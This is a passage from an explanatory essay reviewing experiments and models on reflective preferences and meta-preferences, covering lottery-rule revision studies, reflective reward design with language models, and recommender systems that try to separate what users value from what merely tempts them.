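In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report such an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They offered participants six rules that economists usually treat as part of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when only A and B are available. Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries they had not yet seen, with prizes between $0 and $30.

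If a participant selected transitivity and that decision came up for payment, she made the first two choices and the rule determined the third. Otherwise she made all three herself. Selecting a rule therefore meant delegating a choice to it, and on average about 85% of participants did so. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and only about 11% selected those. So most participants were not just avoiding effort or agreeing with whatever the experimenter proposed.

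Everyone then answered 33 lottery questions from earlier studies in which people had often broken these rules. Participants who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not selected it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the lottery choices could not have told who wanted to follow the rule.

In the last stage, participants saw each conflict on a single screen. In one example, a black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, a grey one a 40% chance of $6, and a white one a 20% chance of $7. A participant has chosen black from all three, but grey when only black and grey were available. White is plainly worse than black, so its presence should not matter. She reads on the screen that the rule would have given her black both times. She can change either lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

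Participants resolved 47% of the 468 such conflicts by changing their lottery choices to fit the rule, and 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% unresolved and dealt with the remaining 3% in some other way. They changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29% of conflicts with the rule that one should take a lottery offering better chances at every prize level. That last rule lowers the overall rate considerably because it produced 194 of the conflicts. Weighting the six rules equally would raise the rate from 47% to about 57%.

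The unresolved conflicts are hard to interpret. Participants probably left some unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 to make their own choice instead of using the rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. But a person can also want a rule in general and an exception in a particular case, as the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler have argued. For example, a woman who wants to plan her own evenings but lets the assistant do it in the week of a funeral doesn't need to revise either choice.

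### Obeying a rule and endorsing it

The opposite rules also provide a check on the revisions. The few participants who had selected opposite rules later saw, in the same neutral wording, where their choices conflicted with those rules. If people revise because they are told they have broken a rule, they should revise just as readily for a silly rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only one of the six rules, independence. It requires someone who chooses lottery A over B to choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C.

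| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed lotteries | Dropped rule | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

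In the laboratory, people treated sensible and silly rules differently, including those who had selected both a rule and its opposite. These participants changed their lottery choices in 40% of conflicts with the sensible rule and 19% of conflicts with its opposite, so the difference does not arise only because the silly rules attracted unusual people.

In the online experiment, people revised their lottery choices to fit the opposite of independence, a rule that makes no sense, exactly as often as they did to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers and the difficulty of the rule, and found that people who scored worse on comprehension questions were more likely to select the opposite rule. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means we cannot tell from the revisions alone which rule people endorsed. The first stage gave some indication, since 75% had selected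 independence and 25% its opposite.

Another online result suggests some deference. Participants took a test on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those who scored below average changed their lotteries in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their lotteries in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If people changed their lotteries mainly because they saw the point of the rule, the better scorers should have done so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation. One participant in the online study said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. Someone who is unsure may sensibly use a rule as a tiebreaker without strongly endorsing it.

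People may also accept a rule because they have heard only one side. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) make this criticism of the experiment in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. A rule stated in the abstract is simple and attractive, while the reasons for breaking it, such as regret at giving up a sure thing, only become vivid in a particular case. Earlier researchers had presented arguments both for and against independence, and their results were much less favourable to it. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, participants found the argument against independence more compelling in each of two problems, even though most had followed the rule in one of them. In a 2017 study, Eli taught people three rules for such problems. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made choices that break independence.

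Even a sincere revision shows only that a person wants their choices to follow a rule, not that they endorse the desires behind those choices. These rules require choices to be consistent with one another and do not rule out wanting any particular thing. The participant in the example could satisfy the rule by taking black both times or grey both times. The unwilling delegator delegates every evening, so her choices are already consistent and none of the six rules would produce a conflict for her to resolve.

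To find her meta-preference, an assistant would have to offer specific rules, such as "I plan at least two evenings a week myself". It could also offer the opposite rule, then show her a month in which she broke the one she chose. If she kept the rule and changed next week's settings, that would be fairly good evidence that she wants to act differently, but it would not show that she objects to *wanting* to delegate.

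### The same gamble in two forms

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the attraction of a well-phrased rule by never stating one. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, and showed them the same few investment plans in seven formats. In one version of the questions, the two plans that differed only in their last step paid these amounts to spend each year:

| Plan | 25% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
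|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $52,000 | $108,000 | $150,000 |
| Riskier | $52,000 | $225,000 | $108,000 |

One format showed a plan as a chain of chance events, each with even odds, and another showed only the final odds, as in the table. The plans were the same in both formats, but students often chose differently. In one pair of questions, 25% took the first option when they saw the chain, compared with 43% when they saw the final odds.

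The students then saw the two answers on one screen and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same. Students who thought they should be the same could keep either answer, switch both, or change their minds and leave the conflict alone. They revised towards agreement in 46% of these conflicts. As a control, students also saw pairs of answers that already agreed, and they revised only 1.9% of those.

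That control shows that students do not change their answers whenever someone invites them to. But it does not rule out that they only wanted to appear consistent, because such students would also revise the pairs that conflicted and leave the others alone.

Better evidence against a general wish to look consistent is that the students did not move towards one principle, under which a later decision should not depend on whether one turned down a safe option to reach it. Students broke this principle in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end of a second session, while their overall rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Some may really think that giving up a sure $100,000 a year changes what they should do next. However, turning down the safe option made about as many students more cautious as it made bolder, which careless answering would also produce.

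When students revised an answer, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the revised choice, because they think the questions helped students understand their preferences. But the second explanation is equally consistent with the questions having created a new preference. Armstrong restricts his procedure to one-step hypotheticals because of this possibility.

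The wording may also have pushed students. They read on the screen that they had made one choice in one question, "but" the opposite choice in another. Benjamin and colleagues recommend "and" for future studies, because "but" can suggest an error. The two versions of a plan also had the same letters, which made it easy to see which answers were supposed to match. Very few students admitted to choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted, and of those, more had left a conflict unresolved than had revised it. These self-reports are weak evidence, though, because someone eager to please the experimenters has a reason not to admit it.

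### What remains after a few weeks

Benjamin and colleagues invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. They answered the same kinds of question from scratch, usually with different amounts of money, and then went through the revision process again. This second session gives some evidence about whether reflection has a lasting effect.

By the second session, part of the effect had worn off, most clearly for choices that break transitivity. By one count, the average student began the first session with 1.1 sets of these and ended it with 0.1. The average was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second session, then fell to 0.2. Students had shown that they could put the options in order, and usually wanted to, but this changed their later unassisted choices only a little. Other inconsistencies also returned in part.

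More encouragingly, the students' revised choices agreed across the two sessions more often than their first choices did (72.2% compared with 68.1%). Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Someone who only wanted to look consistent could have settled on one consistent set of choices in March and a different one in April, so the higher agreement suggests that reflection brings people closer to something fairly stable. But even for the students who saw the same amounts, the gain was only about five points, and more than a fifth of their revised choices changed within a month.

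Their statistical model leads to a similar conclusion. It attributes the revisions to a fall of about 70% in the variance of random error, with no clear change in how much risk students wanted to take. This result depends on the model being right, since a simple count shows a small shift towards riskier choices. If it holds, reflection mostly removed random error, which helps in estimating someone's attitude to risk. But an unendorsed desire is not random error, so the unwilling delegator could answer every question carefully and still accurately report that she wants the assistant to plan tonight.

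Neither experiment included real decisions. All the retirement plans were hypothetical, and the students received the same payment whatever they chose. Benjamin and colleagues say they have not validated the assumption that revised choices are closer to what people really want, and suggest checking whether people's later real choices match their revised ones. Few workers in the earlier savings survey carried out their plans to save more, which is a reason to doubt that they would match.

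People can fail to act on a reflective view they sincerely hold, as an unwilling addict does. If the delegator says on Sunday that she wants to plan her own evenings but then delegates every night through Friday, more reflection on Saturday will probably produce the same answer as on Sunday. Repeated sessions can show that her reflective view is stable, but the assistant still needs the method's initial normative assumption to give that view priority over what she wants on Friday.

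### Reflection in conversation

Both experiments require the researcher to know in advance which answers conflict. This is possible for lotteries, but nobody can write down beforehand what a particular person means by "respectful" behaviour or a good evening. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a language model to find out through conversation. Their system learns a separate reward function for each user, in five steps:

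1. It sorts recordings of an AI agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical example from each.
2. The user says whether the agent behaved respectfully in each example, and why.
3. The language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user responds, and can revise the earlier judgements.
4. The model judges new examples and asks the user about the one it is least sure of.
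5. With the whole conversation in its prompt, the model labels further behaviour as respectful or disrespectful. Developers can use these labels as rewards for training an agent.

To measure its uncertainty in the fourth step, the system compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels, p₁ and p₀:

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

An example with model probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2. One with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about it first.

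Blair and colleagues tested the system, built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, in two small studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was being respectful. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in a series of dilemmas. After the conversation, every participant labelled 50 cases. They compared the system's predictions on some of these cases with those of a similar system that collected examples and explanations but skipped the reflective dialogue. They also trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's labels.

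| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Neural network, 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Car dilemmas (9 people) | 65% | 53% | 79% |

Guessing would score about 50% in both studies. The conversation needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, so it is efficient when people differ a lot and labels are scarce. Participants did differ. They used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on the same set. In the second study, though, collecting 30 labels worked much better than the conversation.

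The benefit of reflection is fairly clear in the first study, where the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 5 to 13 points. It is uncertain in the second, which had nine people and an interval of 4 to 27 points. It is also unclear whether the system helped people express their own views or gave them new ones. The participants labelled the test cases *after* the conversation, and five of the 21 had reconsidered their idea of respect because of features the system suggested. If the system persuades someone that an agent should collect rubbish before apples, it will then predict her labels better even if she did not hold that view before.

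Blair and colleagues would reply that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, so there may be no earlier view for the system to distort. That is plausible for apple-picking agents, which people have no opinions about beforehand, but less so for how people spend their own evenings. A better test would be to give similar people different suggestions, have them label cases before the conversation and again some weeks later, and check whether their definitions had diverged. If so, the recorded definitions would reflect the system's suggestions as well as the users' views.

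The assistant could apply the same five steps to the delegator's own behaviour. It would show her a typical example of each kind of evening it had planned, and she would explain which ones she was glad to have handed over. It might learn that she welcomes the help when she is ill and dislikes it when friends are visiting, which a record of delegation could never show. But if the assistant asked in the third step whether she had considered what delegating does to her independence, she might well say that it worried her, whatever she had thought before, because few people would tell an attentive interviewer that they don't care about it.

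### Recording reasons as well as preferences

People give reasons in conversation, and a system that stores only a ranking loses those reasons. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong starting point because people construct them from reasons and values. The standard theory of rational choice can be used to check whether preferences are coherent, but not whether they are acceptable. Two of the co-authors, Franklin and Ashton, had earlier argued for taking meta-preferences into account.

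*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to meta-preferences. A ranking that puts career above relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. It also cannot express that someone looks after her health *in order to* be there for her children. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair rankings by excluding choices made under addiction, correcting for biases, or adding meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that all these repairs borrow a normative idea from outside the theory. Adding meta-preferences also doesn't supply the missing reasons, since "she would rather prefer to plan her own evenings" is still only a comparison.

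They instead propose "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people care about and why. Such a model limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but leaves open which values anyone should hold. In one version, a value is an attentional policy, roughly something a person looks out for when choosing. An interviewer can use this structure to decide what to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the interviewer could ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keeping a promise under pressure. An assistant asked for health advice might learn this way that the user cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

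Edelman and colleagues also want these models to separate changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. An assistant needs the same distinction to tell the delegator's change of mind from a lapse. Edelman and colleagues describe the programme as still mostly theoretical, and so far it consists of a list of requirements and some early examples.

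Defenders of meta-preferences should concede that the reasons behind them matter. Suppose two people let an assistant plan their evenings, but both wish they wanted to do the planning themselves. One is afraid of losing her judgement, so she might be satisfied if the assistant explained its choices and asked for her opinion. The other wants her evenings to be her own work, so explanations would not help her. A record of the meta-preference alone would not distinguish between them. But a system could store the reason too, which would also help it notice when the wish no longer applies.

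Reasons cannot replace meta-preferences, however. The delegator can give an excellent reason for planning her own evenings and an equally good one for resting. To learn which reason she wants to be moved by, the assistant has to ask her, and her answer is a meta-preference. Edelman and colleagues also rely partly on what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and community, which they want models to separate from signals such as fads and addictions. This standard would help with compulsive scrolling, but it could go wrong for a willing delegator with unusual tastes, whose contentment might look to most people like dependence.

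Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and are agreed on by the people affected, rather than the preferences of individual users. A personal assistant, for example, should follow the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, how far an assistant should take over someone's evenings depends partly on what people in general think an assistant is for. This could protect users from a system that exploits their weaknesses. A defender of meta-preferences will answer that a good assistant would ask what kind of person its user wants to be.

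People also cannot always give reasons for their choices. One participant in the car study decided several hard cases on first instinct, or "vibes". According to research that Benjamin and colleagues review, explaining one's reasoning helps with classroom mathematics but can make people worse at decisions that depend on feeling. A woman may be sure that she doesn't want to be someone who gives up her evenings, yet have no idea why. An assistant that counted only values people could explain would either ignore this value or prompt her to invent a reason for it.

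## Platform records of viewing, rating and returning

Talking with people about their reasons takes time, and most users of a video or social media platform will never do so with its recommender system. Platforms rely instead on the records they already collect of what users watch, how they rate it and when they come back. These records cover ordinary behaviour over months or years, which laboratory experiments rarely do, but they mix content a user is glad to have seen with content that merely held her attention. Researchers have proposed ways to separate the two using each kind of record, and every proposal needs an assumption about which the user really wants.

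### Why a long session is ambiguous

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The host means well, and their model likewise assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, to show that the problem would remain even if platforms had no interest in profit.

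In the model, a user watches a stream of items, such as videos. Her considered system 2 wants to go on after each item with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and she gets nothing more out of the session. Each item also appeals to her impulsive system 1 with probability p, and when it does, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. She leaves once system 2 has had enough and an item fails to appeal to system 1. On average she watches this many items:

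1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term counts the items she wants, including the one after which system 2 would stop, so it is always at least one. The second counts the items she watches only because of system 1, and it can be zero in a given session.

Two imaginary users, Cara and Dana, have the same average session:

| User | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
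| Cara | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Dana | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

More data on session length would not help, because the two women's session lengths have the same distribution, not just the same average. For example, a session ends after one item only if system 2 has had enough and the item does not appeal to system 1. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Cara and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Dana. In general, the length of a session plus one is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and swapping p and q leaves the sum's distribution unchanged. A platform with a million of Dana's sessions could work out that her two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, but not which belongs to system 1 and which to system 2. Peysakhovich's two reward functions could be swapped in much the same way.

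The difference matters a great deal to the users. Let each wanted item be worth v to system 2, and let W be the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes. Her average gain from a session is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 4 and W = 1, Cara gains 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 and Dana gains 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

Now suppose the platform switches Dana to videos that are more gripping, which raises p and changes nothing else. With p = 0 she would watch 2 items and gain 6. As p rises, her sessions get longer and her gain shrinks, until at p = 6/7 she watches 8 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, she stops visiting, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and can foresee that the session would leave her worse off. A platform that measured success by session length would see steady improvement and then lose her. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform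 heavily and then quit "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no gain.

Gripping content is not always bad. If the more gripping videos are also better, so that each is worth 4 + 2p to Dana, her gain peaks at 7 when p = 0.5. Long sessions can also be misleading when nobody is acting on impulse, as when a user has to watch a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught her.

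### Asking after the session, and interrupting it

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. One is to ask users how satisfied they are after a session and compare the answers with how long they stayed. If the answers measure system 2's gain, the model implies these averages for Cara and Dana:

| Items in the session | Cara's gain | Dana's gain |
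|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 53.3 | −9.3 |

In most of her long sessions Cara stayed interested, while in most of hers Dana couldn't stop. The survey therefore distinguishes two users who could not be told apart by session length. More generally, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is larger than p and eventually falls if q is smaller. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than viewing records, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys mainly to decide how much to trust the viewing records.

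A platform could also put breaks into the feed. Suppose one item in five is a reminder to take a break, which never appeals to system 1 and never satisfies system 2. Dana still watches her 2 wanted videos, but her unwanted ones fall from 4 to about 1.8, because a break gives her a chance to leave. Cara's unwanted videos fall only from 1 to about 0.7. Dana's total drops from 6 to 3.8 and Cara's from 6 to 5.7, so an experiment with breaks could tell them apart without asking them anything. This works only if breaks affect nothing but the impulse to continue. If Cara left because the reminders irritated her, she would look like Dana.

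Both methods also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences, a normative assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. If Dana enjoys losing track of time in the evening and is glad that she can, the model would still count her last four videos as a loss. A survey might correct this if she said she was happy with her evening, but she might equally report regret because she thinks she ought to feel it. As in Peysakhovich's model, system 2's preferences are also not meta-preferences, since Dana could want to leave without having any view about whether she should find the videos so gripping.

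They also suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on the platform and comparing this with how much they actually spend. The difference should reveal the unwanted items, but minimising it would be a poor objective, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing.

### When ratings and choices disagree

A viewer who rates a video badly and then watches ten more like it has given the platform two conflicting pieces of evidence. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use such conflicts to work out what she values. In their model, each item has an enrichment u, which is the value she gets from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. Both can differ from one user to another. She picks the available option with the highest choice score, and her rating depends on a separate rating score:

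choice score = λC·u + (1 − λC)·v

rating score = λF·u + (1 − λF)·v

The weights λC and λF lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that λF is larger, because people usually reflect more when rating something than when choosing it.

Take a video with a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 3. If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, the video has little value and a lot of appeal. If the weights are the other way round, it is a valuable video that hardly tempts anyone:

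| λC | λF | Enrichment u | Temptation v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 | 1 |

Both rows reproduce the two scores exactly. Subtracting one formula from the other shows why:

u − v = (rating score − choice score)/(λF − λC)

The numerator comes from the data and equals −2 here. The sign of the denominator comes from the assumption, so the assumption alone decides whether the video is more enriching than tempting. The size of the difference between the weights also matters. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the same scores would give u = −7 and v = 13, and the video would come out as harmful instead of mediocre.

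The assumption is plausible for someone who flicks through thumbnails late at night and rates videos the next day, but less so for someone who picks a demanding documentary because she thinks it will be good for her and then gives it two stars because it bored her. The timing of the choice also matters. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher gave enrichment a lot of weight when ordering the film but much less when deciding what to watch each evening, and a single λC for each user cannot represent both.

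Even when λF is larger, a low rating need not express a meta-preference. Someone can think a reality show is worthless, rate it accordingly, and still be content to be a person who watches it. Anwar and colleagues allow enrichment to be a user's stated preferences, her long-term benefit or some other value, as long as it is what she genuinely wants to optimise. These can differ, as they do for Frankfurt's willing addict.

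### Estimating temptation from clicks and ratings

A platform doesn't observe u, v or the weights, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them all at once. They choose values that keep two kinds of error small: the difference between predicted and actual ratings, and a penalty for each time the user passed over an option with a higher predicted choice score than the one she took. They also describe each user and each item by a few numbers, which lets them use other people's tastes to estimate one person's.

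Pooling the data in this way may not rule out the second row of the table. If all users had the same weights and saw the same qualities in each item, a model with λC and λF swapped and u and v recalculated would fit every click and rating equally well. Differences between users may narrow the possibilities, but only if the assumed form of those differences is right.

The platform also needs to know something about what users do when they leave. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of these outside options follow a bell curve, and that the platform can find out their average enrichment, for example from a short survey. It then recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user ignores it:

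P(chosen) · u(item) + (1 − P(chosen)) · average u(outside)

The best recommendation can depend on what a viewer would otherwise do. Suppose a lecture has an enrichment of 9 but she picks it only 10% of the time, while a popular science show has an enrichment of 5 and she picks it 70% of the time.

| What she would otherwise do | Recommend the lecture | Recommend the show |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble online (enrichment 1) | 1.8 | 3.8 |
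| Revise for an exam (enrichment 8) | 8.1 | 5.9 |

The platform should recommend the show to the gambler because it will keep her from gambling, and the lecture to the student mainly because she will probably turn it down and go back to her revision. If the platform has misjudged how a viewer spends the rest of her time, it could make the wrong recommendation even with a perfect estimate of how enriching each video is.

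Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each user had 50 rounds of recommendations from their method or from one of four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. Their method produced the most enrichment in every scenario they reported, including those where it had to estimate users' tastes. When the outside options were tempting but had little value, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or even by true enrichment, because it kept users away from those options.

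These simulations could not test the assumption about the weights, because the researchers drew λF from a distribution centred near 0.75 and λC from one centred near 0.25, and redrew them for any user who broke the assumption. The simulations showed that the method can work if people fit the model.

They also used MovieLens, which has 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, so they reconstructed plausible choices from the dates of the ratings. They set λF = 1, which assumes that ratings measure enrichment perfectly, and estimated how tempting each film was. Then they treated the estimates as the truth and simulated another 50 rounds. Their method again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

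Anwar and colleagues go too far in saying this proves that the method works for "real items by real users". Only the ratings were real, not the choices or temptations, and nobody watched a film because the method recommended it. Setting λF = 1 also removes the difficulty in the worked example, because enrichment then equals the rating.

A more direct test, based on an idea that Anwar and colleagues mention in passing, would offer new users of a platform a choice between their recommender and one that maximises engagement. They expect that users would always choose theirs, because it serves the self that makes the choice. If some people declined it, that would be modest evidence that they don't mind being tempted. As with gym contracts, though, a user who accepts it may just be agreeing to whatever sounds virtuous.

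### Return visits as evidence of value

Users' decisions to return to a platform may be a better guide to their preferences than their decisions to keep watching. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) start from the intuition that people keep coming back to a platform that is useful to them, whereas clickbait brings them back only for a short time. They infer a user's preferences only from what she saw in each session and when she next returned, ignoring likes and watch time.

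In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which she visits. If s is the time since a past session, her current rate is

μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where the sum runs over all her past sessions and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. The number α₁ is how many further visits a session triggers through system 1, on average, and α₂ is how many it triggers through system 2. Both depend on what she watched. The two β's determine how quickly each effect fades. The identifying assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so that system 1's pull fades faster.

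For example, suppose a session triggers half a visit on average through each system, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.1 per day. Just after the session, system 1 adds 1 visit a day to her rate and system 2 adds 0.05. A week later, system 1's contribution is almost zero, while system 2's is still about 0.025. If she returns after a week because of that session, system 2 is almost certainly responsible.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, both effects can be identified from enough data generated by this model. In experiments on synthetic data, they recovered them and showed that recommending for system 2 gave simulated users much more utility than recommending for engagement. They did not test the assumption on real users.

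The formula stays the same if the two systems swap names. Return visits can therefore show that some content has a short effect and other content a long one, but calling the long effect utility requires the assumption. The name is reasonable if people get bored with content that merely grabs them. The assumption can fail for habits, which are also long effects but which people may not endorse. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which whether someone visits may have little to do with her experience of the platform.

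Habits do more damage when particular content creates them. If a woman opens an app on the train every morning whatever it showed her the day before, the model can mostly attribute this to μ and learn nothing from it about her preferences. But if a certain kind of video makes her more likely to return for weeks, the model will count it as useful even if she would rather not have the habit. The lasting effect of the payments in the phone experiment suggests that habits can persist this long.

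Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, use a model in which returning partly sustains itself. With different letters from theirs, a user's next visiting rate is

current rate × (1 − d + g·z)

where d is a natural decline, g is how good the last recommendation was, and z is her remaining interest, between 0 and 1. If d = 0.1 and the recommendations become worthless (g = 0), someone who used to visit ten times a day will still be visiting at a rate of 4.8 times a day after seven disappointing visits. Her past visits explain her return better than anything she has recently enjoyed.

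Inferring utility from returns would lead to a bad mistake about the woman who delegates her evenings unwillingly. Each well-planned evening may leave her a little less used to planning, and so more likely to open the assistant over the next few weeks. The system would then infer that she valued these evenings most.

Measuring value by return visits can also make useful content look worthless. A video on fixing a leaking tap has succeeded if the viewer never needs another, and an assistant that taught the delegator to plan for herself would lose a regular user. The method is therefore better suited to content that people need repeatedly, such as news, than to content that solves a problem for good.

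### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter by comparing its engagement-based feed with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

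Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with both sets mixed together in random order. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds. Each person judged tweets from both, so the comparison does not depend on two groups of users being alike. The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
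|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

For tweets in general, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, which is evidence against the idea that engagement mostly reflects impulses people regret. But the political tweets it chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, even though users said they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

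Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on stated preferences might look like. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used the resulting feed.

The stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-based feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about either side after reading the tweets did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

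A feed that ranks content by people's stated preferences could show them more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of content from people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, whereas favouring one's own race or religion may be more automatic. If that is right, asking people to reflect will not remove every preference that others find objectionable.

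It may not remove every preference that users object to, either. The survey asked a first-order question, whether someone wanted to see tweets like this one. A reader may truthfully answer yes to an attack on her opponents and still wish that she didn't enjoy such attacks. To learn this, the researchers would have had to ask a further question, such as whether she was glad that she wanted tweets like that.

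In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The rule adds a goal users had not asked for, but it applies only where their answers gave no reason to prefer one tweet to another, so it is easier to defend than overruling those answers.

The stated-preference feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. That pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side, so the drawback might shrink with a larger one. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past them. The chronological feed didn't purely reflect deliberate choice either, because the algorithm had influenced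 which accounts people followed, a small example of a system changing the preferences it learns.

### Letting users change the feed

According to Milli and colleagues, users rarely tell platforms what they want through surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", so engagement remains the main target for ranking. An earlier method by Milli and others, as Anwar and colleagues describe it, treats the use of a button such as "show me less of this" as an anchor for what a user values, and counts other behaviour only to the extent that it helps predict the anchor. This lets a platform learn more from a few explicit statements, but it assumes that pressing the button always means the same thing. One person may press it because a video is worthless, another because she has already seen it, and a third because she likes such videos more than she wants to.

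Users can express these differences in ordinary language. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) concerns recommender systems that users control with natural-language requests. A user could write, for example, "show me fewer celebrity videos, even though I always click on them". This would tell the system that she has a desire but does not want that desire to determine what she sees, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition. No record of her clicks could have shown this. A request for "more long documentaries" would be less informative, since it might express a simple liking for documentaries.

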